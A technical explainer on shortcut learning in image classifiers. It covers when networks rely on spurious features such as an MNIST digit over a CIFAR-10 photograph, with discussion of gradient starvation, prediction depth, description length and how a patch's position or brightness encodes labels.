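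$$b_c \qquad \text{and} \qquad b_s(2p - 1)$$

On a conflict image a = −y, so after one step its margin yf is proportional to

$$b_c^2 - b_s^2(2p - 1)$$

With b_c = 1, b_s = 3 and p = 0.95, the gradients are 1 and 2.7, and the conflict margin is proportional to 1 − 8.1, which is negative, so the model gets every conflict image wrong. With b_s = 0.5 and the same correlation, the margin is proportional to 1 − 0.225, and the model gets them all right. Strength appears squared because a strong input makes its weight grow faster and is then multiplied by that larger weight, whereas correlation affects only how fast the weight grows. With b_s = 3, the correlation would have to fall below about 56% for the model to classify conflict images correctly after the first step.

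Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove the same condition for very wide networks whose output is nearly linear in the weights. The core and spurious signals initially grow at rates of β_c/2 and β_s(2α − 1)/2, where α is the share of images in which the spurious feature agrees with the label and β corresponds to b² above. If β_s(2α − 1) exceeds β_c, the expected margin on conflict images is negative for some time after training begins. They assume that separate weights process the two parts, which is not true of a convolutional network that slides the same filters over a digit and a photograph.

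If p is below 1, the conflict images that the model gets wrong after the first step keep a high loss and continue to change the weights. The loss can approach zero only if the core part outweighs the spurious part, so the linear model eventually classifies these images correctly, given enough steps. At p = 1 there are no conflict images to change the balance, and the weights stay in the ratio b_c to b_s throughout training.

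But the linear model always uses the core part, even at p = 1. With strengths of 1 and 3, the parts contribute to the score in the ratio 1 to 9. Replacing the core part with one from the other class would reduce a score of 10 to 8. Shah and colleagues saw no such shift in their networks. The example can explain why a strong spurious part determines the prediction when the two parts indicate different classes, but not why the photograph had no visible effect.

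### Gradient starvation

One possible explanation is that the gradient shrinks as the network learns to classify images from the digit. Under the logistic loss, an example with margin m contributes a gradient scaled by 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.047 once the margin reaches 3. Images that the network already classifies confidently from the digit therefore supply less than a tenth of their original gradient for learning about the photograph. In the linear model at p = 1, this slows both weights equally. It hinders learning of the core part more when the network starts learning that part late, because most of the gradient is gone by then.

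Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this gradient starvation. They analysed a class in which every example contains one feature and only a fraction λ contains a second. The second feature never occurs in the other class, so it is a perfect clue whenever it appears. Suppose that training stops when the network is 1 − δ confident about examples with the first feature. They proved, under strong assumptions about the data and the starting weights, that its confidence on an example with only the second feature is then at most

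$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda \log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}}$$

With λ = 0.1 and training to 99.99% confidence, this limit is 72%.

They also added a shortcut to photographs by making the dogs brighter and the cats darker. A standard network then classified 100% of the altered test images correctly, but only 43.2% of the untouched ones, which is worse than guessing. Their conclusion that the network had learned only brightness goes slightly beyond the evidence. Untouched photographs still differ in brightness, so a network that relied mostly on brightness and slightly on features such as whiskers could also fail on them.

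*Gradient Starvation* (2020) turns the idea into a definition. Let s_i be the strength of feature i in the training data and z_j* the network's response to feature j at the end of training. Feature i starves feature j if

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

Strengthening one feature makes the network respond less to the other. The paper proves this for a nearly linear network trained with cross-entropy loss and weight decay on data with two labels and two slightly coupled features, when the strengthened feature is the stronger of the two.

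An experiment in the same paper closely fits Shah and colleagues' definition of simplicity. A network with 500 hidden units classifies points in a plane that form two interlocking crescents. If no straight line separates the crescents, the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. If the crescents are moved slightly apart, so that a straight line just fits between them, the network learns almost that line and ignores the vertical coordinate, even though that coordinate is about as informative as before. The curved boundary did not return with longer training, dropout, weight decay, a different optimiser or a different architecture.

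Strength and simplicity are still separate ideas. Strength in this theory depends on how large a feature is and how consistently it lines up with the label, whereas simplicity depends on how many pieces the decision boundary has. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) equates the two by treating Shah and colleagues' simple features as ones that correlate highly with the label. This works for slabs if "correlation" means linear correlation, since a symmetric slab has none, but it is an assumption for a digit and a photograph.

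### A shortcut that hides an XOR

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) closed some of the gaps in the 2020 theorem. Their network also has one hidden layer, but they train both sets of weights on the logistic loss and follow training for longer. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The core feature is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two, so the label is +1 when they differ and −1 when they match. Neither number alone helps predict the label. The third number is the spurious feature. It equals the label except in a fraction λ of the examples, the conflict examples.

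They proved that if λ is small enough, and shrinks faster than 1/log d as the inputs get longer, the network ends up with accuracy close to 100% on the matching examples and close to 0% on the conflict examples. This holds after about log(d)/η steps, which would have been enough to learn the XOR without the spurious feature.

The proof divides training into phases:

1. In a very short opening phase, each hidden unit's weight on the spurious feature comes to have the same sign as the unit's output weight.
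2. The spurious weights then grow exponentially. The XOR weights also grow, and by a similar percentage per step, but the spurious weights get a head start from an extra term that is larger by a factor of √d. By the end of this phase the network's answers follow the third number.
3. For the rest of training, the matching examples have large margins and push only weakly. The spurious weights keep growing, more slowly, and the growth of the XOR weights falls off exponentially with the square of the spurious weights.

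At first, the network just learns the core feature slowly. Training actively suppresses that feature later, once the shortcut has made most of the training examples easy to classify. This suppression is gradient starvation in a nonlinear network.

The outcome changes if λ stays fixed at a large enough value. In simulations with 100-dimensional inputs, the spurious weights grew, overshot and shrank again, and several hidden units began to learn the XOR around step 500. Accuracy on the conflict examples eventually reached 100%. The network kept the spurious feature, but used different units for it and the XOR. In a run with λ = 0.1, the XOR weights stayed suppressed.

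LaBonte and Muthukumar have no full proof for a fixed λ, but they solved an idealised version with a single unit. Once the spurious weight has settled, the XOR weight grows exponentially at the rate

$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

The rate is about 0.28 with 5% conflict examples and about 0.09 with 1%, so the core feature takes about three times as long to catch up with 1%. With no conflict examples, the rate is zero and the core feature never catches up. A network that ignores the core part at a correlation of 99% may not have trained for long enough, but at a correlation of 100%, more training would not help.

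### Colour before shape

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) looked beyond digits and slabs and compared cues that belong to one object. They drew simple shapes on a black background and made shape, size, orientation and colour each predict the label perfectly. Every image of the first class, for example, had the first shape, size, orientation and colour. They then tested the network on every combination of cues and scored its answers four times, once against each cue. With three classes, a network that uses only colour scores 100% when colour defines the right answer and 33.3% when any other cue does.

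Scimeca and colleagues trained a plain feedforward network, a small convolutional network (ResNet20) and a vision transformer, each from ten random starting points. All three relied on colour far more than on any other cue. The feedforward network and the transformer used colour almost exclusively, while ResNet20 also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers removed colour from the set of predictive cues, size became the dominant cue. They argue that the preference comes from the cues themselves, since such different architectures shared it.

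The pattern was less extreme on photographs of faces, where all three architectures relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. None of these cues fully accounted for the networks' accuracy, so the networks were probably using some unlabelled feature of the faces.

Their explanation is based on the number of solutions, whereas gradient starvation is based on the route that training takes. They measure a cue's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description that reproduces it. Earlier theory had shown that many more settings of a network's weights produce functions with short descriptions than with long ones. If colour-based solutions take up far more of the space of possible weights than orientation-based ones, training is more likely to reach a colour-based one. To support this, they found that estimates of the cues' complexity matched the networks' preferences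 well, and that the loss rose more gently around solutions based on the preferred cues. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts* reports a related result by Chiang and colleagues, who found that in Shah and colleagues' illustrative two-feature example, the simple solution fills a volume about a million times larger than the complex one.

The two explanations are compatible, but searching for weights without gradients could distinguish them. If abundance explains the preference for simple features, picking weights at random until some set fits the training data should also yield mostly simple solutions. Starvation could not produce that result, because it requires gradients. The experiment that Shah and colleagues started from a slab network suggests that the path training takes matters to some extent, because the same data and architecture led to different features from different starting points.

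### How far the 2020 experiments reach

In MNIST-CIFAR, the digit agrees with the label in every training image. In both the linear example and the XOR model, this is the only setting in which nothing corrects the shortcut, so we can't assume that a network would also ignore the photograph completely at a correlation of 95%. Shah and colleagues tested an imperfect simple feature, but only with slabs, not images.

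The image results also come from only three pairings, all with an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. Shah and colleagues match the digit to the linear feature and the photograph to the slabs by analogy, without counting pieces. The digits also differ from the photographs in other ways: they are white on black, they have no background clutter, and handwritten 0s look much alike. Any of these differences could increase the digit's strength in the sense of b_s. The photographs were also slightly less reliable in practice, since GoogLeNet got only 95.4% accuracy from them on new images. The slab experiments don't have this problem, because the complex features alone were enough for 100% accuracy.

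The experiments also don't show that these architectures are unable to represent the photograph along with the digit. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained networks in successive rounds with a constraint meant to force each round to learn something new. The middle layers of the later networks contained substantially more information about the CIFAR-10 half than those of the early ones.

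Shah and colleagues inferred what their networks relied on from the outputs alone, so the networks may still have computed a lot of information about the cars and trucks without using it to predict the label.

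## What happens when the misleading part is harder to learn than the real one?

If both parts predict the label perfectly in training but the misleading part is harder to learn, the network usually learns the real part and can classify images by it alone. Murali and colleagues found this with Dominoes whose misleading half was a CIFAR-10 photograph and whose real half was a digit, a piece of clothing or a Japanese character. When the misleading half was an MNIST digit, the same type of network failed. They attribute the difference to how hard each half is to learn, so their explanation needs a measure of difficulty that works for photographs.

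### Why counting linear pieces doesn't work for photographs

Shah and colleagues defined simplicity for features that are single numbers, where it can be measured by counting how often the label changes along a line. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and a boundary in that many dimensions can bend in any direction. Applying the definition to cars and trucks would require knowing the best possible accuracy and the smallest number of flat pieces a boundary needs to reach it, and nobody knows either.

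Counting pieces for one particular set of photographs doesn't help. In 3,072 dimensions, a single flat boundary can separate almost any 3,073 points, whatever their labels, so a set of 3,000 photographs would get the lowest possible count even with random labels. The count would rise as the set grew.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, point out that researchers define an easy feature in very different ways. Some count linear segments, while others reduce each feature to one bit and add more noise to the harder one. Qiu and colleagues also object that designers build datasets such as the Dominoes ad hoc, which makes claims about how complex the planted part is hard to justify.

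Measuring difficulty with a trained network gets around the counting problem, but it risks the circularity that Shah and colleagues wanted to avoid. To prevent this, researchers can measure the difficulty of each part on its own, then join the parts and check whether the measurements predict which one the network uses.

### Prediction depth

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, proposed to measure how many layers a network needs before its answer to an image is settled. The procedure is as follows:

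1. Train a network, run its training images through it, and record the values after each layer, from the raw pixels (layer 0) to the output probabilities.
2. Run the image of interest through the network. At each layer, find the 30 training images with the most similar values, and take their most common label as that layer's guess.
3. Find the earliest layer after which the guess no longer changes. This is the image's prediction depth.

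In the notation of Murali and colleagues, with f^k(x) as the guess for image x at layer k,

$$\text{PD}(x) = \min\{\,k : f^{k}(x) = f^{i}(x) \text{ for all } i > k\,\}$$

Suppose the guesses from layer 0 to layer 5 are truck, car, truck, car, car, car. The depth is 3. The guess "car" at layer 1 doesn't count, because layer 2 reversed it.

Murali and colleagues use 29 neighbours and report that anything from 5 to 30 gives similar results. They also wanted to apply the measure to half-trained networks, so they leave the depth undefined if the neighbours split almost evenly between two classes in any of the last three layers.

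The difficulty of a dataset is the mean depth of its images. Murali and colleagues got 2.2 for MNIST, 3.9 for Fashion-MNIST, 5.0 for Kuzushiji-MNIST, 5.9 for SVHN and 6.8 for CIFAR-10. Baldock and colleagues had tested three of these datasets and found the same order. They also found that a network tends to learn low-depth images earlier in training.

As a check, Murali and colleagues ranked four of the datasets by the average uncertainty of a group of linear classifiers, a measure that doesn't involve layers. This gave the same order but different gaps between the datasets. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST scored almost the same, at 0.491 and 0.527, while CIFAR-10 scored much higher, at 1.593.

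### Six pairs of blocks

Murali and colleagues chose three core blocks and tested each with a harder and an easier spurious block above it. The blocks showed the digits 0 and 1, coats and dresses, airplanes and automobiles, or two Kuzushiji-MNIST characters. They made the easiest block by adding a white 5-by-5-pixel square to the top left corner of one of the two characters. The top half matched the label in every training image. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, four times on each pair, then measured its accuracy on new images of the same kind (validation accuracy) and on images with the top half blacked out (core-only accuracy).

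| Spurious half (mean depth) | Core half (mean depth) | Validation accuracy | Core-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | 99.12 ± 0.27% | 98.95 ± 0.30% |
| MNIST (2.2) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | 99.95 ± 0.05% | 50.75 ± 2.96% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | Kuzushiji-MNIST (5.0) | 98.91 ± 0.16% | 98.30 ± 1.08% |
| MNIST (2.2) | Kuzushiji-MNIST (5.0) | 99.97 ± 0.05% | 50.48 ± 2.64% |
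| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | MNIST (2.2) | 99.74 ± 0.07% | 99.5 ± 0.66% |
| Character with patch (1.1) | MNIST (2.2) | 99.97 ± 0.04% | 68.78 ± 20.03% |

Core-only accuracy stayed above 98% with a photograph on top, but was no better than guessing with a digit there. Blacking out the photograph lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points. Validation accuracy was slightly higher for the networks that failed than for those that succeeded, so it could not be used to detect the failure.

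The blank could partly explain the figures near 50%, but Shah and colleagues' randomisation test used no blank and led to the same conclusion for images with a digit above a photograph.

The 68.8% mean in the last row may not describe any single run, since two runs near 50% and two near 88% would produce roughly the same mean and spread. Murali and colleagues report that the network relied on different features depending on its random starting weights. They think this happened because the two halves are close in difficulty, with depths only 1.1 apart.

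There are two reasons to be cautious about that explanation. First, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are only 1.7 apart, and that pair gave a clear result with a spread of 3 points. The networks would have to go from consistent to erratic somewhere between 1.7 and 1.1, and only one pair is on the erratic side. Second, the blank top half could also explain the erratic scores. In training, a missing white square meant the other class, so a black top half counts as evidence for that class. A network that used both halves would be biased toward that class on every core-only image, and its score would depend on the strength of the bias.

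The depths seem to come from a different experiment. They match the values for VGG16, an older convolutional network, on the full ten-class datasets, whereas the Dominoes experiment uses two classes and a ResNet-18. Telling a 0 from a 1 is much easier than telling ten digits apart. MNIST and CIFAR-10 would very likely stay in the same order in the Dominoes setup, but a gap of 1.1 might not remain.

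### Harmful and benign features

Murali and colleagues use these results to divide spurious features into harmful and benign ones. Let Ψ be the difficulty of predicting the label y from the image X for a network M, measured for example by mean prediction depth. A spurious feature s is harmful for M if

$$\Psi_M^{P_{\text{train}}}(X, y) < \Psi_M^{P_{\text{train}}}(X, y \mid \text{do}(s))$$

Here do(s) means that the experimenter breaks the link between s and the label, for instance by assigning the digits at random. The feature is harmful if breaking the link makes the task harder for this network, and benign otherwise.

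The paper's example is a network that has to sort numbers into even and odd. A white patch on every odd number would be harmful because it is easy to spot. If the corner instead held a second number, always composite beside an even number and always prime beside an odd one, it would predict the label just as well. But telling primes from composites is harder than telling odd from even, so the network would ignore the second number. The definition depends on the network M, so a feature can be harmful for one network and benign for another. For example, if only one of two networks can detect the position of a white patch, that position can be harmful for that network and benign for the other.

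This definition compares difficulties and does not mention test accuracy, so experiments like the one with six pairs are needed to test whether harmful features lower it. A feature can meet the definition without lowering accuracy much, because average difficulty hides differences between images. Photographs are harder than clothes on average, but some photographs are very clear and some coats look like dresses. A network might use the photograph only for those coats. Breaking the link would then make the task slightly harder, so the photograph would count as harmful even though using it had barely lowered core-only accuracy.

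Murali and colleagues also relate prediction depth to usable information, which is the information about the label that a given family of predictors can extract from an image. Ordinary mutual information, by contrast, stays the same if someone encrypts the image losslessly, even though no network could then read it. They prove that a dataset with a shortcut contains more usable information for a convolutional network than the same dataset without one, provided that the prediction depths in the two are far enough apart and three other assumptions hold. In their measurements on Kuzushiji-MNIST, adding a patch for each class lowered the mean depth from 5.25 to 1.06 and the remaining uncertainty about the label from 0.0585 to 0.0024.

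### One network, two verdicts

A network trained on images of a digit above a vehicle, where both halves match the label in every image, relies on the digit. It therefore fails the benchmark if the vehicle is called the core part and the digit the spurious one. If these names are swapped, the network passes with the same training images, labels and weights.

Shah and colleagues' networks relied on the digit alone, which is a failure if the digit is the planted part but would be a complete success if the photograph were. Murali and colleagues tested almost the same combination with the photograph as the planted part, placing airplanes and automobiles above digits, and their network scored 99.5%.

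A benchmark whose planted part is always easier to learn than the real one can't show that networks prefer spurious features as such, because the spurious feature is always the easier one too. At a correlation of 100%, a network couldn't prefer features for being spurious anyway, because a feature is spurious due to what happens at test time, and the training data contain no information about that. The benchmark does show that networks use the easier part. A designer who expects real shortcuts to be easier to learn than real objects has a good reason to build it this way.

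The same ambiguity arises with text. *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* describes a language model fine-tuned to separate Spanish code from English prose. When given Spanish prose or English code, the model classified it by language. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the model was meant to detect code or language.

When the digit and the vehicle match in fewer than 100% of the images, exchanging their roles changes some labels as well as the names. At 95%, labelling by digit instead of by vehicle changes 5% of the labels. The vehicle then predicts the original label better, but the digit is still easier to learn. Predicting which of the two a model will rely on requires measuring ease and accuracy in the same unit.

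### Code length

That unit can be the bit. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, imagine that Alice and Bob have the same images, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob. If they share a network that gives the correct label a probability of p, Alice can send that label in about −log₂ p bits. This is close to zero when the network confidently predicts the correct label, and one bit when it considers two classes equally likely.

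They begin with an untrained network and have to pay nearly full price for the first labels. Both then train the network on the labels sent so far, using the same method and the same random seed, so they end up with identical copies. The next labels cost less, and they continue in this way to the end. Alice never sends any weights, because Bob can compute them himself. The method is called prequential coding, and its total cost is

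$$L_{\text{preq}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 p_i(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where p_i is the network trained on the first i − 1 labels. Without any learning, the 60,000 MNIST labels take 199,000 bits and the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels take 166,000. With the best networks that Blier and Ollivier tried, the totals were 4,100 and 45,300 bits, or about 0.07 and 0.91 bits per label. By this measure, too, the photographs are much harder than the digits.

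This total still includes what the labels would cost if Bob had the finished network from the start. Marty and colleagues subtract that amount to isolate the cost of the learned rule:

$$L(p_N) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[-\log_2 p_i(y_i \mid x_i) + \log_2 p_N(y_i \mid x_i)\big]$$

A rule's code length is the summed excess loss, or the area between the learning curve and the level it finally reaches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the excess loss is 1 bit for each of the first 100 labels, 0.5 bits for each of the next 900, 0.1 bits for each of the next 1,000, and zero after that. The code length is 100 + 450 + 100 = 650 bits. If the network reached the same levels with a tenth of the images, the code length would be 65 bits. In this sense, a rule is simple if a network learns it from few examples.

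In practice, researchers retrain the network at intervals rather than after every image. Marty and colleagues train a new network at each of a series of exponentially growing dataset sizes, and use it to encode the images up to the next size.

For some years it was unclear whether this sum measures the length of a description. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) calls the estimate useful but not rigorous. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has since proved that the sum is, on average, an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights, as long as the network fits its training labels almost perfectly.

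The true length could still be well below this bound. One reason, according to Blier and Ollivier, is that a large network may overfit the first few images and then encode the labels of the next ones less efficiently than it would by guessing. Their best CIFAR-10 network predicted new labels better than guessing after 1,000 images, but needed 5,000 to make up for the extra code length it had accumulated early on. The code length also changed when they kept the architecture but altered the training method, so it describes a feature as learned by a particular network with a particular training method.

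### When does the better rule pay for itself?

Code length makes it possible to put numbers on Marty and colleagues' idea that a network behaves like a program that compresses the labels. Describing a rule p costs L(p) bits once. Each label then costs H + D(p) bits on average, where H is the uncertainty that no rule could remove and D(p) is the excess due to the rule's own errors. For N images, the total is L(p) + N(H + D(p)). Since NH is the same for every rule, comparing rules only requires

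$$\text{cost}(p) = L(p) + N \times D(p)$$

Setting the costs of a simple and a complex rule equal gives the crossover, the number of images beyond which the complex rule is cheaper:

$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{simple}}}{D_{\text{simple}} - D_{\text{complex}}}$$

Suppose a digit rule takes 200 bits to describe and needs 0.3 extra bits per image, while a vehicle rule takes 2,000 bits and needs no extra bits. Their total lengths are equal at N = 1,800 / 0.3 = 6,000 images. The digit rule is shorter overall below that number, and the vehicle rule is shorter above it.

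| Training images | Digit rule | Vehicle rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 6,000 | 2,000 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 20,000 | 6,200 bits | 2,000 bits |

With two equally common classes, a digit that matches the label 95% of the time leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the label per image, close to the figure in the example. At 99% it leaves only 0.08 bits, and the crossover moves from about 6,000 images to about 22,000. At 100% it leaves none, so there is no crossover. The match is 100% in all six of Murali and colleagues' pairs, so on this account a larger training set would not have helped the networks that failed. LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis has the same structure, but with training time in place of the number of images.

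### A digit, a colour and a strip

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on EMNIST, an enlarged version of MNIST with 280,000 digits. The network has to say whether a digit is at least 5. Each image has three features:

- The shape of the digit is the core feature. Flipping some labels at random makes it less reliable.
- The colour depends on the label and on which of two sources the image belongs to. In one source, small digits are green and large ones red. In the other, it is the reverse.
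- The strip in the rightmost column, 32 pixels high, is a binary watermark from a bank of K random patterns, and each source has its own bank.

The strip identifies the source but, on its own, contains no information about the label. Together, the strip and the colour determine the label, because red means "large" beside a pattern from one bank and "small" beside a pattern from the other. To use the strip, the network has to learn which source each of the 2K patterns belongs to.

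In Scenario A, there is no strip, no label is flipped, and one source supplies 75% of the images. Colour therefore predicts the label correctly for 75% of the images, and shape does so for all of them. Colour is quick to learn but leaves about 0.8 bits of uncertainty about each label. Networks used colour when trained on little data and shape when trained on more, so extra data made them more robust.

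In Scenario B, extra data has the opposite effect. The two sources are equally common, so colour alone doesn't predict the label. The experimenters flip 15% of the labels, which limits the shape to 85% accuracy and leaves about 0.6 bits of uncertainty about each label. With 50 patterns in each bank, strip and colour together still predict every label, even the flipped ones, because the digit's colour depends on the label after flipping. To use them, the network has to memorise 100 patterns. The network relied on the shape at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the strip and colour at large ones. A new source, with new patterns or a different colour scheme, could then mislead it.

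In Scenario B, the misleading part is harder to learn than the real one, as the photographs were in the Dominoes, but it also predicts the training labels better. Its difficulty therefore makes it benign only while the training set is small. If a dataset contains both an easy colour and a hard strip, there may be an intermediate range of training-set sizes where the network relies on the shape.

A larger K widens that range. It adds patterns to memorise, so the strip rule takes longer to describe but predicts no better or worse, and the crossover comes later. (One caption in the paper has it coming earlier, which contradicts the text and the formula.) Making the shape less reliable brings the crossover earlier, because each image then adds more to the description length under the shape rule.

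Marty and colleagues predicted the crossovers by estimating each rule's code length from networks trained on images in which they had shuffled all the other features. They then trained separate networks on the complete images and recorded the size at which permutation importance shifted from one feature to another. The predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976 across settings that included banks of 1 to 100 patterns.

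This result is impressive because learning curves for single features predicted what happened when the features competed. It is less convincing as evidence that networks minimise description length. The estimated length measures how many examples a feature takes to learn, so any theory in which quickly learned features win until they cause too many errors would predict a similar pattern. The networks were also all small, with two hidden layers of 256 units, because each point on a learning curve requires training a new network.

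The theory also assumes that each rule uses its own separate features, as Marty and colleagues acknowledge. It therefore predicts a sudden switch, but their networks switched gradually. Ordinary photographs have many features that each partly predict the label, so there may be no single dominant feature to switch from.

### Where difficulty may not decide

The six pairs are too few to separate difficulty from appearance. The harder, spurious half always came from CIFAR-10, and the easier half was always a white figure on black, so a network biased toward bold shapes on plain backgrounds would have produced nearly the same results. A more informative test would pair Fashion-MNIST with Kuzushiji-MNIST, which look more alike and differ in depth by 1.1, and use each in turn as the core part, but Murali and colleagues did not try this pair.

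Qiu and colleagues show that there is no sharp line between harmful and benign spurious features when the correlation is imperfect. Their inputs are lists of +1s and −1s, and both features are parities, meaning the product of a chosen set of entries. The more entries in the product, the harder it is to learn. They measured how long a small network took to learn the core parity alongside a simpler spurious one. Learning took longer when the spurious parity was simpler or the correlation was stronger, but even a spurious parity almost as complex as the core one caused a substantial delay. With an unlimited supply of fresh data, the network eventually learned the core parity fully, even at a correlation of 99%. With limited data, the delay worsened final performance. They designed the spurious features to be simpler than the core ones, so they did not test whether a harder one would be harmless.

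Speed of learning can also be a poor guide to which feature a network ends up using. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) describes networks trained from scratch on a version of Waterbirds in which the birds were 40% smaller. On the test images, the networks' answers agreed with each of two shortcut labels more often than with the true label, although early in training they had learned one of the shortcuts more slowly than the true label. The paper suggests that the networks came to rely on this shortcut because of how well it predicted the training labels. That would fit a cost that depends on both L and D, but not the simpler rule that a network ends up using whatever it learns first.

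Difficulty also depends on the network. Baldock and colleagues compared prediction depths in two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and VGG16, and in a fully connected one. Image difficulty matched more closely between the two convolutional networks than between VGG16 and the fully connected network. Prior training matters too. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network needs fewer bits to describe a complex rule because it has already learned part of it.

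The two measures of difficulty could disagree about the same feature. A single unit in the first layer can respond to one particular pattern of pixels, so a network might recognise the strip within a few layers, which would give the strip a low prediction depth. But the network needs examples of all 100 patterns, 50 in each bank, which makes the code long. Nobody has yet compared the two measures on this dataset.

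## Does it matter where the patch sits and what it looks like?

A patch's position and appearance affect how easily a network learns the shortcut, and sometimes whether it can learn it at all. Changing either can make the patch useless to one kind of network while another learns it easily. The effect depends on how the patch indicates the label.

### Four ways to mark a class

A designer can mark a class by a patch's presence, position, colour, brightness or pattern. Any of these can predict the label perfectly.

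| Code | Example | After a left-right flip |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | One of two classes has a white square in the corner | Unchanged |
| Position | Cars have the square on the left, trucks on the right | Reversed |
| Colour or brightness | Every image has a square, and its grey level depends on the class | Unchanged |
| Pattern | Normal X-rays carry the letters ABC, X-rays of pneumonia carry XYZ | Mirrored, but still different for each class |

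The codes also differ in how a network classifies a clean image (one without a patch). With a presence code, one class has no patch in training, so a clean image resembles that class. With the other three codes, every training image has a patch, so a clean image resembles none of them. The network's prediction then depends partly on which patch a missing patch happens to resemble. Moving or recolouring the patch avoids this problem.

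### Position

The network that told stars from moons by their location had learned to use position, but it used the position of the objects themselves, not of an added patch. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, an article by three of the researchers who devised the example, describes the network as fully connected, with three layers. Each first-layer unit in such a network has a separate weight for every pixel, which makes location very easy to use. The total brightness of the top right and bottom left quarters of the image, minus that of the other two quarters, is positive for every star and negative for every moon. One unit can compute this difference, but no weighted sum of pixels can recognise the points of a star wherever the star appears.

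Murali and colleagues added white patches to the images in Kuzushiji-MNIST, a dataset of Japanese characters, with a different patch position for each of the ten classes. They then trained VGG16, a convolutional network, on these images. It classified only about 8% of the characters correctly when the patches were absent, slightly worse than guessing. The same architecture trained without patches got about 98%.

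Simple linear classifiers could use the patch too. Their average uncertainty was 1.04 on the original characters but 0.107 on the marked ones, which is lower than on ordinary MNIST digits. As with the stars, a classifier only needs to give each class a large weight at the location of that class's patch.

The 8% doesn't quite prove that VGG16 had learned nothing about the characters, because the network had never seen an image without a patch. Moving each patch to another class's location would have been a better test. A network that used only the patch would then get nearly every image wrong, while one that also used the character would get some right.

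An architecture that can't detect position is immune to this kind of code. Murali and colleagues give the example of sorting digits into even and odd, with a white patch in the bottom left corner of every even digit and in the bottom right corner of every odd one. They contrast a fully connected network with Deep Sets, an architecture that cuts the image into tiles, processes each tile separately with the same function φ, and combines the results. In its usual form, it adds them up and passes the sum to a second function ρ:

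$$f(x) = \rho\Big(\sum_i \varphi(x_i)\Big)$$

Here x_i is the i-th tile. If the two corners are otherwise black, moving the patch from one to the other reorders the terms but leaves the sum unchanged. Deep Sets therefore can't use the patch and has to learn the digits. The fully connected network learns the patch's position instead and does poorly when the patch is placed at random.

The sum that provides this protection also discards the arrangement of strokes across tiles, which helps to tell digits apart. The protection works only against position codes. If even digits had a patch and odd digits had none, the two sums would differ by the contribution of a white tile, and Deep Sets could easily learn the shortcut.

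Convolutional networks fall in between. A convolutional filter responds to a white square much the same way wherever the square is, but later layers can still use the location of that response, as the result for VGG16 shows.

### What random flips remove

A designer can also remove a position code by altering the training images. Engineers often flip photographs left to right at random during training to add variety. If cars have a patch on the left and trucks have one on the right, random flipping puts the patch on the left in half of the images of each class, so its position no longer predicts the label.

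With more classes, flipping may remove only part of the code. If ten positions formed five mirrored pairs, the patch's position would still narrow the answer to two of the ten classes. Left-right flips leave a code that uses top and bottom intact, but they break the stars-and-moons code because they move a star from the top right to the top left, where the moons were. Rotating the image by 180 degrees would preserve that code, since it moves the star to the bottom left.

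Flips have no effect on colour or presence codes. Small random shifts don't remove a left-right code, because they move the patch by only a few pixels and the two corners are much further apart. An augmentation that removes one shortcut may therefore fail against another.

### Ten shades of grey

Decoy-MNIST is a benchmark that uses brightness and makes position uninformative. Zhang, Williams and Toni (2023), in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, follow a recipe that Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez published in 2017. They add a square of 4 by 4 pixels to a randomly chosen corner of each MNIST digit and set its pixels to

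$$255 - 25 \times \text{label}$$

on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A 0 gets a white square, a 5 gets a mid-grey one with a value of 130, and a 9 gets a nearly black one with a value of 30. The benchmark is still in use. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, use it to test methods for steering networks away from shortcuts.

Brightness is a less convenient code than position because no class has a location of its own. A linear rule can still use it. Let b be the brightness of the square, which a network can get by adding up the corner pixels, since the other three corners are usually black. Let t = (255 − b)/25, so that t equals the label. Then give each digit k the score

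$$2kt - k^2 = t^2 - (k - t)^2$$

and choose the digit with the highest score. This is always the digit closest to t. But the correct digit beats its neighbours by only 1, even though the weights on t go up to 18, so a small error in t can change the answer. A missing square has a brightness of 0, which makes t equal to 10.2, and the rule would call every clean image a 9.

Zhang and colleagues trained a network with two convolutional layers on this dataset. It got 99.5% of the test images right when the squares had the correct brightness, 81.9% when the experimenters reassigned the brightnesses at random, and 62.7% when there were no squares. A network trained on clean digits got about 99% in all three cases.

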